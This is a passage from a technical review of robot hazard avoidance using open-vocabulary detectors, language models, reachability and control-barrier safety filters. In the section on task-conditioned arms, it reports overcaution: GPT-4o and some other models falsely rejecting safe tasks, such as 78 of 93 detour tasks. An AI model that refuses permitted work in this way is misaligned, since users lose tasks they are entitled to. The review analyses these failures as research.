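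Negation carries the same risk. "Pan without a lid" contains two nouns that a detector can match, and the word that reverses the meaning does not correspond to anything in the image. As with "knife near a child", it is probably better to prompt for the two objects separately and leave the rest to the rule:

$$\text{pan on hob} \wedge \neg\,\text{lid on pan}$$

An engineer can then test each prompt separately. But the rule still works only if the detector doesn't report a lid that isn't there, and the missing-parts result suggests that it often will.

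### Why detectors report absent objects

A detector's training may do little to teach it to reject a phrase. CLIP only has to score an image's own caption above the others in its batch, most of which describe quite different scenes, so it need not learn a fixed score that separates present objects from absent ones. Training on captions with marked regions often has a similar gap. The phrases come from a description of the image, so almost every phrase has a matching region, and the model learns to locate objects without learning to check whether they are present.

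Mumuni and Mumuni (2024), in *Segment Anything Model for automated image data annotation*, tested Grounding DINO on brain scans, chest X-rays, and photographs of coffee leaves and tomato seeds, using phrases that matched nothing in the picture. Prompts such as "blue mask" and the filler text "lorem ipsum" returned many boxes. These false boxes generally had higher scores than the correct boxes drawn when the phrase did match something, so raising the score threshold would have removed correct detections first. Most of the false boxes covered a large part of the image, and a box around the whole picture was often among the highest-scoring.

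This result comes from plots of scores, and the researchers do not give an error rate. X-rays and leaf close-ups are also very different from kitchens. Two other experiments counted false detections in ordinary or outdoor photographs. Thakur and Singhal ran OWL-ViT on 100 COCO photographs, prompting it only for classes that were absent according to the labels. At a threshold of 0.1, it reported a detection for 649 of 17,947 prompts, or 3.6%, which is 36 times the rate in the earlier false-alarm example. For 6% of image-class pairs, whether it made a false detection depended on the wording of the prompt. GLIP, an older detector that also mixes words and images early, did far worse on the forest images without people, reporting about 21 people per image at a threshold of 0.25.

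Searching stored embeddings for a newly added name has the same weakness, because some object in the store will always be the closest match. *Fast and Reliable Open-Vocabulary Object Search with Absence Detection from Robot Memory* (Paul, Butani and Martinson, 2026) reports that, in apartment scans, systems that search by text or visual embedding labeled an absent object as absent at most 9% of the time. Results improved when the robot first searched written captions of its images and then checked the best candidates visually. This method was at least as reliable as running a detector on everything and used about a tenth as many detector calls.

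### Filtering detections by size

Because most of the false boxes in their images were large, Mumuni and Mumuni discarded every box above a chosen share of the image. They chose the limit for each kind of image by looking at examples. The Dice score measures how well the final outlines overlap the true ones, from 0 to 1:

| Target | Largest box allowed | Dice before | Dice after |
|---|---|---|---|
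| Tomato seeds | 2% of image | 0.10 | 0.83 |
| Leaf-miner damage on coffee leaves | 12% | 0.08 | 0.94 |
| Plastic | 35% | 0.62 | 0.74 |
| Lungs in X-rays | 45% | 0.54 | 0.71 |
| Skin lesions | 90% | 0.58 | 0.78 |

These gains are large, but the scores measure only how well the method outlines targets that are in the picture, not how often the filter leaves nothing when the target is absent.

The filter would work badly on a home robot, because an object's share of the image depends on its distance. Suppose a robot's camera sees an area 1.4 metres wide and 0.8 metres high at a distance of one metre. An open laptop screen measuring 35 by 25 centimetres fills 2% of the image from two metres away, 8% from one metre and 49% from 40 centimetres. With the 12% limit that worked for coffee leaves, the robot would discard a correct detection of the laptop whenever it was closer than about 80 centimetres,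 which is close enough for an arm to spill water on it. The robot would keep discarding the detection in every frame until it moved away.

A robot with a depth camera could filter by physical size instead. It would convert each box's width and height to centimetres and reject a "hair straightener" measured at two metres wide, however far away it is. This would need testing, since a box around a whole room contains many different depths. It also wouldn't remove look-alikes. Mumuni and Mumuni warn that when a phrase loosely matches something else in the image, the false boxes can be about the same size as the target and have fairly high scores. Household errors are often of this kind, such as mistaking a vase for a bowl or a hairbrush for a hair straightener.

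### Training on absent objects and checking the result

SAM 3 has a separate output for whether an object is present, but its measured benefit is modest. In the experiment described earlier, MCC rose slightly but F1 for outlines fell from 65.4% to 63.4%, so SA-Co's combined score rose only 1.5 points, from 50.7 to 52.2.

Hard-negative training had a much larger effect. Carion and colleagues chose absent phrases for which an earlier version of SAM 3 had wrongly drawn outlines, and varied how many they used per training image:

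| Hard negatives per image | Combined score | MCC for presence | F1 for outlines (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 28.3 | 0.44 | 62.4 |
| 5 | 39.4 | 0.62 | 62.9 |
| 15 | 41.8 | 0.67 | 62.4 |
| 30 | 43.0 | 0.68 | 62.8 |

Three-quarters of the improvement in MCC came from the first five phrases. The outlines hardly changed, which supports the explanation that detectors report absent objects because their training rarely includes phrases for objects that aren't in the picture. A robot maker could use the same method for household look-alikes, for example by training on pictures of hairbrushes with the phrase "hair straightener" marked as absent.

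A second model can also check the detector's output. Carion and colleagues trained a version of Llama 3.2, a vision-language model, to judge whether a phrase applies to an image. Replacing SAM 3's presence score with this model's judgement raised the combined score from 54.0 to 61.2, and adding a check of each outline raised it to 62.3. The first check helped most with attributes, where MCC rose from 0.76 to 0.91, but on crowded scenes MCC fell from 0.90 to 0.88.

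These checkers were built to clean training data, and a robot would have to run one for each phrase. For a rule that adds a region, the robot could react to SAM 3's detection immediately and remove the region if the slower checker rejected it. This would shorten false alarms but not recover objects that SAM 3 had missed, and a wrong rejection would remove the region for a real hazard.

### Combining detectors or wordings

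Sun, Atarashi and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Causes and Mitigation of Hallucinations in Large Vision Language Models*, combined the scores of three models to decide whether objects mentioned in machine-written captions were really in the pictures. They fitted the weights on 4,626 examples, half of them labelled as absent:

| Model | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLO-World | 72% | 75% | 66% |
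| Grounding DINO | 70% | 68% | 76% |
| TagCLIP | 69% | 74% | 57% |
| All three combined | 75% | 76% | 71% |

The combination was more accurate than any single model, but only by about two percentage points over YOLO-World. It also missed more real objects than Grounding DINO did alone, 29% against 24%. The fitted formula shows why:

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = -1.73 + 2.67\,Y + 1.61\,D + 2.27\,T$$

Here $p$ is the estimated probability that the object is present, and $Y$, $D$ and $T$ are the scores from YOLO-World, Grounding DINO and TagCLIP. If only Grounding DINO detects the object, even its maximum score of 1 gives $p = 0.47$, just under a cut-off of 0.5. For a rule that keeps towels off a hair straightener, this would discard the detections that a second detector should add. A lower cut-off would keep them but also let in more false detections. The labels were also imperfect, because the people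 who marked the captions were looking for every kind of error, not only absent objects.

Prompt ensembles, which combine several wordings for one detector, gave mixed results. Thakur and Singhal tested four ways to combine them. One, Prompt Consensus, keeps boxes that at least a quarter of the wordings support and gives higher scores to those with more support. Compared with the average single wording, it raised Grounding DINO's AP by 2.9 points on COCO and 5.0 on LVIS. It raised OWL-ViT's AP by 4.4 and 3.4 points, respectively, but lowered OWLv2's by 2.4 on LVIS.

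The average wording is a weak baseline. For Grounding DINO, YOLO-World and OWLv2, the plain class name scored higher than all four ensembles on both sets of images, though OWLv2's lead on COCO was only 0.2 points. On LVIS, Grounding DINO scored 62.3 with the plain name and 57.5 with the best ensemble. An ensemble may still help with a gadget that has no standard name, but each extra wording needs another run of the detector. Thakur and Singhal tested the ensembles only on images that contained the named object, so their results do not show whether ensembles reduce false detections of absent objects.

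Averaging prompts can also favour the wrong region. Deka and colleagues show pictures where individual prompts correctly selected a person, but the average of six prompts selected part of an object or the background. They did not measure how often this happens.

### Setting a threshold for each prompt

With separate thresholds of 0.08 for "human" and 0.1 for "person", OWL-ViT would have found the person at the food truck with either word. But one photograph is not enough to estimate how many false detections the lower threshold would add.

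In a detector such as Grounding DINO, a carefully chosen threshold can also stop being valid when a resident adds a name. *Calibrate Once, Grow the Vocabulary* (2026) describes a way to prevent this without retraining the detector. The method converts the scores so that they no longer depend on the other names on the list. A threshold that limits errors on the original list then remains valid as the list grows. The method is not intended to make detections more accurate.

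For a home robot, this would mean that adding "hair straightener" need not invalidate the tested threshold for "knife". "Hair straightener" would still need its own threshold, which requires the test photographs described earlier.

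## Robot experiments in which a person names the hazard

A detection has to change a robot's route in time to avoid the hazard. Several research groups have tested this with a person saying what to avoid, so the robot did not have to decide what was hazardous. In these tests, naming a new hazard could change a robot's route within seconds. But the experiments covered too few rooms and objects to show how often a detector would miss something a resident had named.

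### From a command to a new safe set

Santos and colleagues start with a map of walls and furniture that the robot builds with its sensors. When someone says "Avoid the floor mat and weights", the robot projects OWLv2's boxes onto the floor and adds them to the failure set. It ignores pixels beyond a set distance, because a box often includes free floor far behind the object. Earlier commands stay active, so a rule about rugs also applies to a rug that comes into view later.

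The safety filter then has to work out where the robot can still avoid the new area. Let $g(s)$ be positive when the robot's state $s$, its position and heading, is outside the failure set, and zero or negative when it is inside. The filter uses a method called Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, which computes, in simplified notation,

$$V(s) = \max_{\text{control}}\ \min_{\text{disturbance}}\ \min_{t \ge 0}\ g(s_t)$$

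$V(s)$ is the lowest value of $g$ that the robot will meet if it drives as well as it can under the worst disturbances the model allows, such as slipping wheels. If $V(s)$ is negative, the robot is no longer guaranteed, under the model, to stay out of the hazard. The filter lets the planner drive while $V$ is well above zero. Otherwise it takes over and drives in the direction that raises $V$ fastest.

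Computing $V$ from scratch for every position and heading takes time. A new mat changes the values mainly near the mat, so Santos and colleagues start from the old values and let the calculation correct them, which they call warm-starting. An update still took three seconds in their timing test.

### A gym mat, a rug and caution tape

Santos and colleagues varied whether the robot's failure set included the named area and whether the robot had a safety filter behind its planner. They ran the experiments in the two simulated homes described earlier and on a real LoCoBot, a small wheeled robot, which they told to avoid an area marked off with caution tape.

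| Failure set | Safety filter | Gym corner | Hallway rug | Caution tape |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Map only | No | Entered | Entered | Entered |
| Map only | Yes | Entered | Entered | – |
| Map and named area | No | Hit an obstacle | Entered | Hit an obstacle |
| Map and named area | Yes | Kept out | Kept out | Kept out |

Only the robot with both features obeyed the command and reached its goal safely. The researchers report one outcome for each robot in each scene, so the results show that the method can work but not how often it fails.

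The filter also slowed the robot. It overrode the planner for 24% of the run in the gym and 62% in the hallway. The LoCoBot took 26.2 seconds to go around the tape, compared with 17.6 seconds for the version that drove through it. Santos and colleagues also tried commands about a coffee spill and about dog toys and laundry, but did not publish measurements for them.

### Commands given while the robot is moving

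In those runs, the person gave the command at the start. Santos and colleagues then repeated the gym scene with the command arriving 6, 9 or 12 seconds into the run. At 9 seconds, the robot without a filter slowed but could not turn sharply enough to miss the mat, while the robot with a filter avoided it. At 12 seconds, the command came too late even for the filter, which could only steer the robot out of the unsafe area as fast as possible.

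The simulated robot's top speed was one metre per second, so it could travel up to three metres during a three-second update. The LoCoBot, limited to half that speed, could travel 1.5 metres. A home robot could avoid much of this risk by stopping when it receives a new rule, if it is safe to do so, and waiting until the filter is ready. Stopping would not help if the named object were out of sight, because the robot cannot add the object's area until the detector finds it.

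### Vague commands and zone size

Santos and colleagues also tested four descriptions of the gym corner and four of the rug. For each, they divided the area of the final zone by the area the robot should have avoided. "Floormat and weights" gave a ratio of 0.83. "Exercise station" gave 4.04, because the detector marked most of the room. In the hallway, the ratio stayed close to 1 for "carpet", "rug", "expensive rug" and "rug in the hallway".

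A zone with a ratio close to 1 can still be in the wrong place. At a ratio of 0.83, the zone left out at least 17% of the gym corner. At 4.04, the person had not meant to forbid at least three-quarters of the blocked floor. The inferred and true zones overlapped fairly little in both scenes. Santos and colleagues attribute this to the distance limit, which leaves out the far parts of an area, and report that the low overlap had little effect on the robot's behaviour because nearby detections matter most.

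The results suggest that naming objects works better than naming the place where they are. "Expensive rug" refers to one object with clear edges, while an "exercise station" could reasonably include most of a room. But the evidence comes from one gym corner and one detector. A robot could guard against misinterpreting a name by showing the resident the zone on a map and asking whether it is right.

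### Outlines instead of boxes

Even when the command is clear, a bounding box includes some of the object's surroundings. Santos and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend that future work use object outlines instead.

The system in *From Words to Safety* (Feng, Zhang and Bansal, 2025) locates objects by their outlines. When a person gives a command, the language model GPT-4o fills in a template with five fields: the type of rule, the object, a buffer distance, a maximum speed and a maximum turning speed. CLIPSeg then marks roughly where the object is in the image. A second model divides the whole image into regions with sharper edges (panoptic segmentation), and the system keeps the regions that overlap CLIPSeg's patch closely enough. It combines these regions from successive views into a 3D model of the object and projects that onto the floor map.

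The template allows rules that a forbidden area cannot express. For "be extra careful near stairs", the safety margin is, leaving out the buffer and the turning limit,

$$l = \max(d,\ v_{\max} - v)$$

where $d$ is the distance to the stairs, $v$ is the robot's speed and $v_{\max}$ is the speed limit. The rule is broken only when $l$ is zero or less, which requires the robot to be both at the stairs and at or above the limit. A robot can therefore pass the stairs slowly.

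Feng and colleagues also replaced the reachability calculation. Their filter simulates 50 short sequences of commands from the robot's current state, picks the one whose worst moment is safest, and searches again around it. This takes 2 to 10 milliseconds, depending on the version, so the robot does not need a three-second update. But the filter no longer formally guarantees that a safe move will always be available later.

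### How much the outlines helped

Feng and colleagues tested the system in simulated homes, gardens and other spaces, with five runs for each instruction. They compared it with a version that used only geometry and a version that used OWLv2 boxes, which was based on the system by Santos and colleagues. Each run had a 35-second time limit.

| Type of rule | Result | Outlines | OWLv2 boxes | Geometry only |
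|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exclusion zones, 20 runs | Rule kept | 100% | 70% | 25% |
| | Timeout blamed on perception | 5% | 45% | – |
| "Beneath" rules, 25 runs | Rule kept | 100% | 96% | 80% |
| | Timeout blamed on perception | 0% | 16% | 0% |

The exclusion zones were clothes, plants, rugs and a swimming pool. The "beneath" rules covered objects such as tables and ladders. Boxes did well on the "beneath" rules partly by accident, because projecting a box around a table onto the floor also blocks the space under the table.

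The comparison does not show how much of the improvement came from outlines. Feng and colleagues gave both versions the same filter, but the versions used different models to find the objects and different methods to combine views. Oversized boxes explain the timeouts well, but they less easily explain why the OWLv2 version broke the rule in six of 20 exclusion-zone runs. Missed or late detections are a more likely cause, and tighter outlines would not fix those. A fairer test would use one detector and change only the shape of the region. SAM 3, which is newer than both OWLv2 and CLIPSeg, would suit this test because it returns outlines that an engineer could also turn into boxes.

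The simulator supplied perfect depth measurements and the robot's exact position. Feng and colleagues also ran a test in a real, cluttered office, where they told a TurtleBot 2 not to go under a standing desk. The geometry-only version tried to go under it, and the OWLv2 version blocked so much floor that it timed out. The version with outlines reached its goal despite reflective screens and errors in the robot's estimate of its own position. The test covered only one command in one office.

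Later processing can also undo the benefit of an outline. *NORM-Nav* (Huo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) outlines an object in the camera image, then draws a rectangle around it on the floor map, with sides parallel to the map's axes. A hallway rug measuring 2 by 0.6 metres, lying at 45 degrees to those axes, would get a square about 1.84 metres on each side, with 2.8 times the rug's area. NORM-Nav still succeeded in 90% of its region-avoidance tests, compared with 60% for an earlier system, BehAV, though most of NORM-Nav's scenes were outdoors.

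NORM-Nav can also relax a restriction. If a person tells the robot to drive through a curtain, the published formula marks the whole rectangle around the curtain as free floor, even where the laser scanner has found an obstacle. A chair behind the curtain, or a wall that the detector mistakes for a curtain, could disappear from the robot's map.

### Errors and delays in interpreting a command

The detector is useful only if the language model sends it the right rule. Feng and colleagues gave GPT-4o 12 instructions five times each. It filled in the template correctly in 52 of the 60 attempts and asked the user for clarification in the other eight.

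Chae, Seo and colleagues (2026), in *Natural-Language to Nav2*, found more errors with smaller models that run locally. They wrote 150 commands for warehouse robots, such as to stay out of a zone for half an hour. The zones were already on the robot's map, so the test measured language errors without any detection errors. Automatic checks rejected badly formed or contradictory rules, but 2% to 16% of the rules that passed were wrong, depending on the model.

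Six of the 40 wrong rules left out a keep-out zone or an instruction to avoid people. The checks could not catch these because a rule with a missing restriction can still be valid. The robot would then drive as if nobody had mentioned the hazard, just as it would after a missed detection. One safeguard is to show people how the robot has interpreted their words. LIMP, a system described in *Scaling Trusted Autonomy* (Quartey, 2026), turns instructions into explicit constraints that users can inspect before relying on the plan.

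Interpreting the command also adds delay. The four models took an average of 1.7 to 3.0 seconds on a desktop computer. A moving robot with Feng and colleagues' fast filter and a detector that takes a fraction of a second might need two to three seconds to start following a new rule. A three-second reachability update might raise that to five or six seconds. These are rough estimates because the times come from different systems and computers.

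### Successful runs and missed objects

Keeping a rule in all 20 runs is weaker evidence about the detector's recall than it seems. If the runs were independent, 20 successes would rule out a failure rate above about 14% with 95% confidence, since $0.86^{20} \approx 0.05$. But Feng and colleagues used only four exclusion instructions, each in its own scene, and a detector that finds a rug in one run will probably find the same rug in the next. If each scene counts as one test, four successes rule out only failure rates above about 53%, since $0.47^4 \approx 0.05$. Neither figure is a miss rate for the detector, because a run can succeed even if the detector misses the object in many frames, or if the route would not have gone near the object anyway.

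A robot can also complete most of its runs while missing many objects. In *NavPatch* (Sun, Tao and colleagues, 2026), a vision-language model names objects that require a change to the robot's map, such as a floor cable that the laser scanner misses, and Grounding DINO locates them. The robot reached its goal without a collision in 43 of 50 real runs, but it failed to make the right correction for 25% of the relevant objects in view, and 41% of the corrections it made were wrong. Many of the errors were away from the robot's path and did no harm in that run, but the same misses could matter on another route.

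None of these experiments tested recall for named hazards. Such a test would need many different objects and homes, and a record of every miss, including those that did not affect the robot's route.

### Keeping more than one possible label

Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *CoSMO*, add the kind of calibration that Santos and colleagues recommended, by keeping every plausible label for an obstacle instead of only the best one. Their robot stores an image embedding for each square of its map and measures the distance between that embedding and the text embedding of each hazard name. It keeps all names within a distance $Q$ and leaves the largest clearance that any of them requires.

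Suppose a square is 0.22 from "cushion" and 0.24 from "cat", and $Q$ is 0.257, about the value in the researchers' simulations. A robot that used only the closest label would treat the obstacle as a cushion and pass close by. CoSMO would keep both names and give the obstacle the clearance for a cat.

A slower "expert" (a person or a larger model) later supplies the correct labels and any new hazard names. $Q$ tends to rise if the correct label was missing from the list, which makes later lists longer, and to fall if the label was there. The lists are meant to include the correct labels 90% of the time.

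Wang and colleagues ran 2,195 simulated searches through scanned buildings, using five hazard categories and ending a run if the robot came too close to a hazard:

| Method | Came too close | Reached all targets |
|---|---|---|
| No hazard labels | 25.5% | 11.3% |
| Best label only | 13.1% | 18.4% |
| CoSMO, correct labels from the simulator | 9.8% | 13.8% |
| CoSMO, labels from Grounding DINO | 10.5% | 16.5% |
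| Largest clearance around everything | 8.9% | 8.7% |

Using a single label per obstacle brought most of the safety gain, although the version without hazard labels also used a different obstacle detector. Keeping several labels made the robot even safer but blocked more routes, particularly through narrow corridors and doorways. In 30 runs with a real four-legged robot, the best label was correct 58% of the time, and the list of labels included the correct one 91% of the time. The robot still came too close to a hazard in five runs and reached its goal in only 14.

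The 90% target is an average over time, so it does not protect each object equally. A robot could meet the target while mislabeling the same cat on every visit to one room. The calibration also starts only after the expert names a hazard. Before then, if no other name is close enough, the robot avoids hitting the object but gives it no extra clearance.

### Giving the command to a learned policy

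Some robots use a vision-language-action model, a learned program that turns camera images and an instruction directly into movements. So far, a resident cannot rely on adding "keep away from the vase" to the instruction instead of using a separate detector or filter.

In *Benchmarking Obstacle-Conditioned Safety in Household Robot Navigation*, Bae, Han and colleagues (2026) put obstacles, including a baby, a vase and a cardboard box, in the same spots in simulated kitchens. They checked whether robots kept further from the more vulnerable obstacles and moved more slowly and smoothly near them. Neither vision-language-action models nor programs built around vision-language models did this consistently, even with explicit safety prompts. The models could often identify which obstacles needed more care but did not move more safely around them.

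Telling such a model what not to do can also fail. *Localizing and Editing the Goal Representation of a Vision-Language-Action Model* (2026) tested one model, OpenVLA, in one simulated scene and found that a negated instruction did not act as a safety constraint. The paper recommends enforcing prohibitions outside the instruction, as the filters by Santos and Feng and their colleagues do.

In *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters*, Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2026) trained a separate safety filter to respond directly to commands such as "avoid the milk box", without first marking a forbidden area. In 50 simulated scenes where a robot arm had to move a block, the filter cut collisions with the named objects from 76% of runs to 46%. The rate was also 46% when the filter received the objects' exact positions instead of camera images, so better detection alone would probably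 not have prevented the remaining collisions in this task.

The filter did respond to the name in the command. In a separate test, the arm touched the named object in 26% of runs and an unnamed one in 74%. When Tabbara and colleagues replaced the objects with ones absent from the filter's training data, such as a moka pot, collisions with the named object rose to 52%.

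## Robot experiments in which a model names the hazard

A resident can name only the hazards they notice. Three research groups have a language model name the hazards instead. Two of their systems appeared earlier: the arm filter by Brunke and colleagues, and CORE, which Ravichandran and colleagues built for mobile ground robots. The newest, described in *Grounding Object-to-Object Hazard Reasoning into 3D Risk Fields for Task-Conditioned Safety* (Sosa Guzmán, Song and colleagues, 2026), is an arm whose vision-language model first decides whether a task should go ahead and then lists what the held object must avoid.

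| | Brunke and colleagues | Ravichandran and colleagues | Sosa Guzmán and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the model receives | Object names | Live camera images | One image and the task |
| Model that names hazards | GPT-4o | Gemma 3 27B | GPT-4o |
| What finds the objects | CLIP with about 200 names | SAM 3 | SAM 3 |
| What limits the motion | Control-barrier filter | Control-barrier filter | Obstacle modulation |

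All three did much better than collision avoidance alone, but each has a different weak point.

### The list of 200 names

In the system by Brunke and colleagues, GPT-4o receives only object names, not images. A segmentation program divides 50 to 200 photographs of the table into regions, and CLIP computes an embedding for each region. The system merges matching regions from different photographs into one object with a shape and position in 3D. It then gives the object whichever name on a list has the most similar text embedding.

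The list is ScanNet200, which *Language-Grounded Indoor 3D Semantic Segmentation in the Wild* (2022) introduced to replace a benchmark with only 20 categories. Its 200 names were drawn from 607 labels in an existing collection of indoor scans. The names on ScanNet's benchmark page include laptop, book, candle, stove, power strip and hair dryer, but not knife, scissors, medicine, child or any pet. Balloon and egg are also missing, but both appear in the experiments, so the researchers presumably added names for them.

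The detector gives an object that is not on the list a name from the list. It might label a sleeping cat on the table a "stuffed animal", and GPT-4o would then be less likely to keep hot tea away from it. It might also label a hair straightener a "hair dryer", but that mistake would matter less because both get hot. The knife in the experiments needed no label because the system already had the name of whatever the gripper was holding.

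Adding "cat" to the list would be easy, but even the existing names are hard to apply correctly. On the ScanNet leaderboard, the top program's labelled areas overlap the true ones by an average of 0.41 across all 200 categories and 0.27 across the 66 rarest. These programs label scans of whole rooms, so the figures do not directly apply to a few objects on a table.

The other two systems have no fixed list of names. In CORE, Gemma 3 generates names from the camera image, such as "wet floor sign", which become SAM 3's prompts. GPT-4o does the same in Sosa Guzmán and colleagues' system. This removes the 200-name limit, but the robot now depends on the model generating a name that also works as a SAM 3 prompt.

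### Recognising dangerous combinations

For each object on the table, Brunke and colleagues ask GPT-4o whether the held object may go above, under or around it, and whether the arm should approach it with extra caution. They also ask whether the arm may rotate the held object. Based on the answers, an arm holding a cup of water keeps the cup upright, does not move it above a laptop, and approaches the laptop more slowly.

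The researchers tested two ways of asking, using a set of more than 50 correct constraints. One put every question into a single prompt, and the other used a separate prompt for each question. The last two columns below convert their results into counts for 100 real constraints:

| Method | Precision | Recall | Real constraints found | Unnecessary constraints added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompts | 60% | 99% | 99 | 66 |
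| Single prompt | 29% | 78% | 78 | 191 |

Separate prompts are clearly better, and the remaining errors are mostly unnecessary constraints. But the researchers adjusted the final prompt on part of the same data until it was accurate enough, so recall on new objects may be lower. GPT-4o also received the correct object names in this test, which CLIP would not always provide.

CORE's prompt describes five kinds of thing to look for, including signs of danger, barriers and people who need space, without listing particular objects. Gemma must write a short justification before its answer. Ravichandran and colleagues compared several models on the 100 images that they also used for their safety theorem:

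| Model | Unsafe regions correct | Safe regions correct | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 67% | 83% | 2.2 s |
| Gemma 3 27B | 85% | 91% | 4.1 s |
| Gemma 3 27B, no justification | 77% | 61% | 2.8 s |
| Qwen3-VL 30B | 73% | 77% | 26.6 s |
| Llava 34B | 56% | 49% | 6.0 s |

Leaving out the justification saved 1.3 seconds but made the answers much worse, especially about where the robot could safely go. More thinking time did not always help, since Qwen3-VL took more than six times as long as Gemma and did worse.

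Sosa Guzmán and colleagues compared newer models as well. They tested each model with an ordinary prompt and with a set of "tools", which are predefined functions that the model fills in. One function rejects the task. The others each record two objects and a spatial relation to avoid, such as "cup", "laptop" and "avoid above". A false rejection is a refusal to do a task that the arm could have done safely:

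| Model | Hazards missed, prompt | Hazards missed, tools | False rejections, prompt | False rejections, tools | Relative cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 25.0% | 7.5% | 79.8% | 0.0% | 1.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 73.9% | 60.3% | 25.6% | 9.3% | 0.7 |
| Gemini ER 2 | 13.2% | 41.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 27.0% | 23.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.7% | 23.6% | 10.9% | 0.8% | 1.7 |
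| GPT-6 | 2.5% | 3.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 4.4 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 6.3% | 10.8% | 0.0% | 1.6% | 10.7 |

The tools raised the F1 score for five of the seven models, and the researchers conclude that they improve hazard detection for most models. But the tools also made four of the seven miss more hazards. For GPT-6 and Claude Fable 5.1, F1 rose even though misses increased, because the models listed fewer false hazards. Listing fewer false hazards doesn't justify missing more real ones when the rule only adds a forbidden region. GPT-6 with an ordinary prompt missed 2.5% of hazards and rejected no safe tasks, which makes it a better choice for safety than the cheaper GPT-4o that the researchers used on the robot.

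The false rejections show why a safety test has to include harmless tasks. Three of the tasks should never go ahead: putting a metal cup in a microwave, putting a fork on a toaster, and pouring soap into a mug that someone wants to drink from. GPT-4o rejected all 96 attempts at these with every combination of inputs, but a robot that refused every task would get the same result. With the image but no tools, GPT-4o also rejected 78 of 93 tasks that needed only a detour and 49 of 90 that involved no hazard. With the tools and a text description of the scene, it rejected 24 of the detour tasks and 30 of the hazard-free ones. It rejected none of either kind only when it had both the image and the tools.

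### From a named hazard to a forbidden region

Gemma's answers in CORE combine a name with one of four spatial terms:

- ON marks a surface that the robot may or may not use, such as a floor.
- NEAR marks a solid object.
- AROUND marks an object and a margin around it, such as a wet floor sign and the floor beside it.
- BETWEEN marks the area enclosed by several objects, such as a line of traffic cones.

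SAM 3 outlines the named objects. The system removes the unsafe pixels from the safe ones, then projects the result onto the floor map.

For AROUND, CORE widens the outline with a filter 50 pixels across, which adds roughly 25 pixels on each side. A margin fixed in pixels covers less physical distance as the robot approaches. With the camera on the real robot, 25 pixels correspond to about 32 centimetres sideways at seven metres away and 14 centimetres at three metres. A home robot that has to stay a metre away from a child would need to add the margin on the floor map instead.

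CORE also draws the same regions whatever the robot is doing, as Sosa Guzmán and colleagues point out. That matters little for a robot that only drives around, but a robot carrying water should avoid a laptop that it could safely pass with a towel. Their own system therefore names pairs of objects. For "avoid above", it extends the laptop's visible points upwards into a pillar, much as Brunke and colleagues do. It then divides the space into small cubes, counts the points in each and smooths the counts into a density $\rho$. The risk field is

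$$\Gamma(x) = 1 + \frac{\ln\left(\rho_{\text{ref}} / \rho(x)\right)}{\kappa}$$

where $\rho_{\text{ref}}$ is the density at the edge of the hazard and $\kappa$ sets how far its influence reaches. $\Gamma$ is 1 at the edge, lower inside and higher outside. With $\kappa = 2$, for example, a place with twice the reference density has a $\Gamma$ of 0.65, and a place with a tenth of it has 2.15.

The system evaluates $\Gamma$ at the corners, face centres and centre of a box around the cup and uses the lowest value, because the gripper can be clear of the laptop while the edge of the cup hangs over it. Obstacle modulation then bends the arm's path around the region. The field can follow an awkward shape without the fitted surfaces that Brunke and colleagues use. However, the system has only five spatial relations and cannot express a hazard that grows with time, such as leaving a towel beside a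 heater, which is safe for ten seconds but not for an hour. The researchers leave such hazards to future work.

### How a control-barrier filter keeps a cup away from a laptop

The other two systems enforce their regions with *control barrier functions*, which *Your Model Already Knows* (2026), a paper on safety filters for vision-language-action models, describes as a fast and minimally invasive way to enforce safety. The designer supplies a function $h$ that is positive outside the forbidden region, zero at its edge and negative inside. The filter then limits how fast $h$ may fall:

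$$\dot{h} \ge -\alpha(h)$$

Here $\dot{h}$ is the rate at which $h$ changes, and $\alpha$ is a function that is zero at the edge and increases with $h$. The cup's maximum allowed speed toward the column above the laptop falls as the cup gets closer and reaches zero at the edge.

Brunke and colleagues demonstrated this with $\alpha(h) = h^2$ for normal motion and a quarter of that for cautious motion:

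| $h$ | Fastest fall per second, normal | Fastest fall per second, cautious |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 0.25 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.06 |
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.0025 |

Suppose a person steers the cup straight towards the column, so that $h$ would fall by 0.5 per second. In normal mode, the filter does nothing when $h$ is 1. When $h$ reaches 0.5, the filter allows only half of the approach speed. It should barely change sideways motion, which does not reduce $h$, so the person can still steer the cup around the laptop. $h$ takes at least 9 seconds to fall from 1 to 0.1 in normal mode, and at least 36 seconds in cautious mode.

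The filter takes much less calculation than the reachability method Santos and colleagues used, because it needs only $h$ and its slope at the arm's current position. But the designer has to make sure a safe command always exists, and the guarantee holds only if the column is in the right place and the laptop does not move.

The filter handles tilting with a penalty for rotating the cup instead of a strict limit, so it is less likely to run out of permitted motions. The median rotation speed was 75% lower with a cup of water than with a dry sponge, but the filter does not guarantee that the cup stays upright.

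### Forty runs without a violation

Brunke and colleagues had a person steer the arm over a table in eight combinations of scene and held object, with five runs of each. Without a filter, the arm broke a constraint in 11% to 70% of time steps, depending on the combination. With the full filter, it broke no constraints in any of the 40 runs.

That count of zero covers only the constraints the system generated. If CLIP had labelled the laptop a "tray", GPT-4o would probably have written no rule about it, and the arm could have carried water over it without changing the count. The result is good evidence that the filter enforces the rules it receives, but it doesn't measure how often CLIP chose the wrong name or GPT-4o overlooked a hazard.

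Two other demonstrations have the same limit. In one, the arm carried a sponge over a laptop but moved a cup of water around the laptop, in a scene with 17 objects. In the other, which Brunke and colleagues describe in a 2025 workshop paper, the filter corrected learned motion programs in a kitchen. It kept a metal cup out of a microwave, a plastic box and a spray can off a stove, a fork away from a power strip, and a bottle of water away from an egg. These examples show the range of hazards the system can represent once it has the right names.

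To test the whole system, people who had not seen its output would have to list the hazards in each scene, and the researchers would count violations against those hazards. They could then repeat the test with objects missing from the 200-name label list. That list is the system's main bottleneck, because an unlisted object never reaches GPT-4o under its own name, however good the reasoning and the filter are.

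### CORE in simulation and on a real robot

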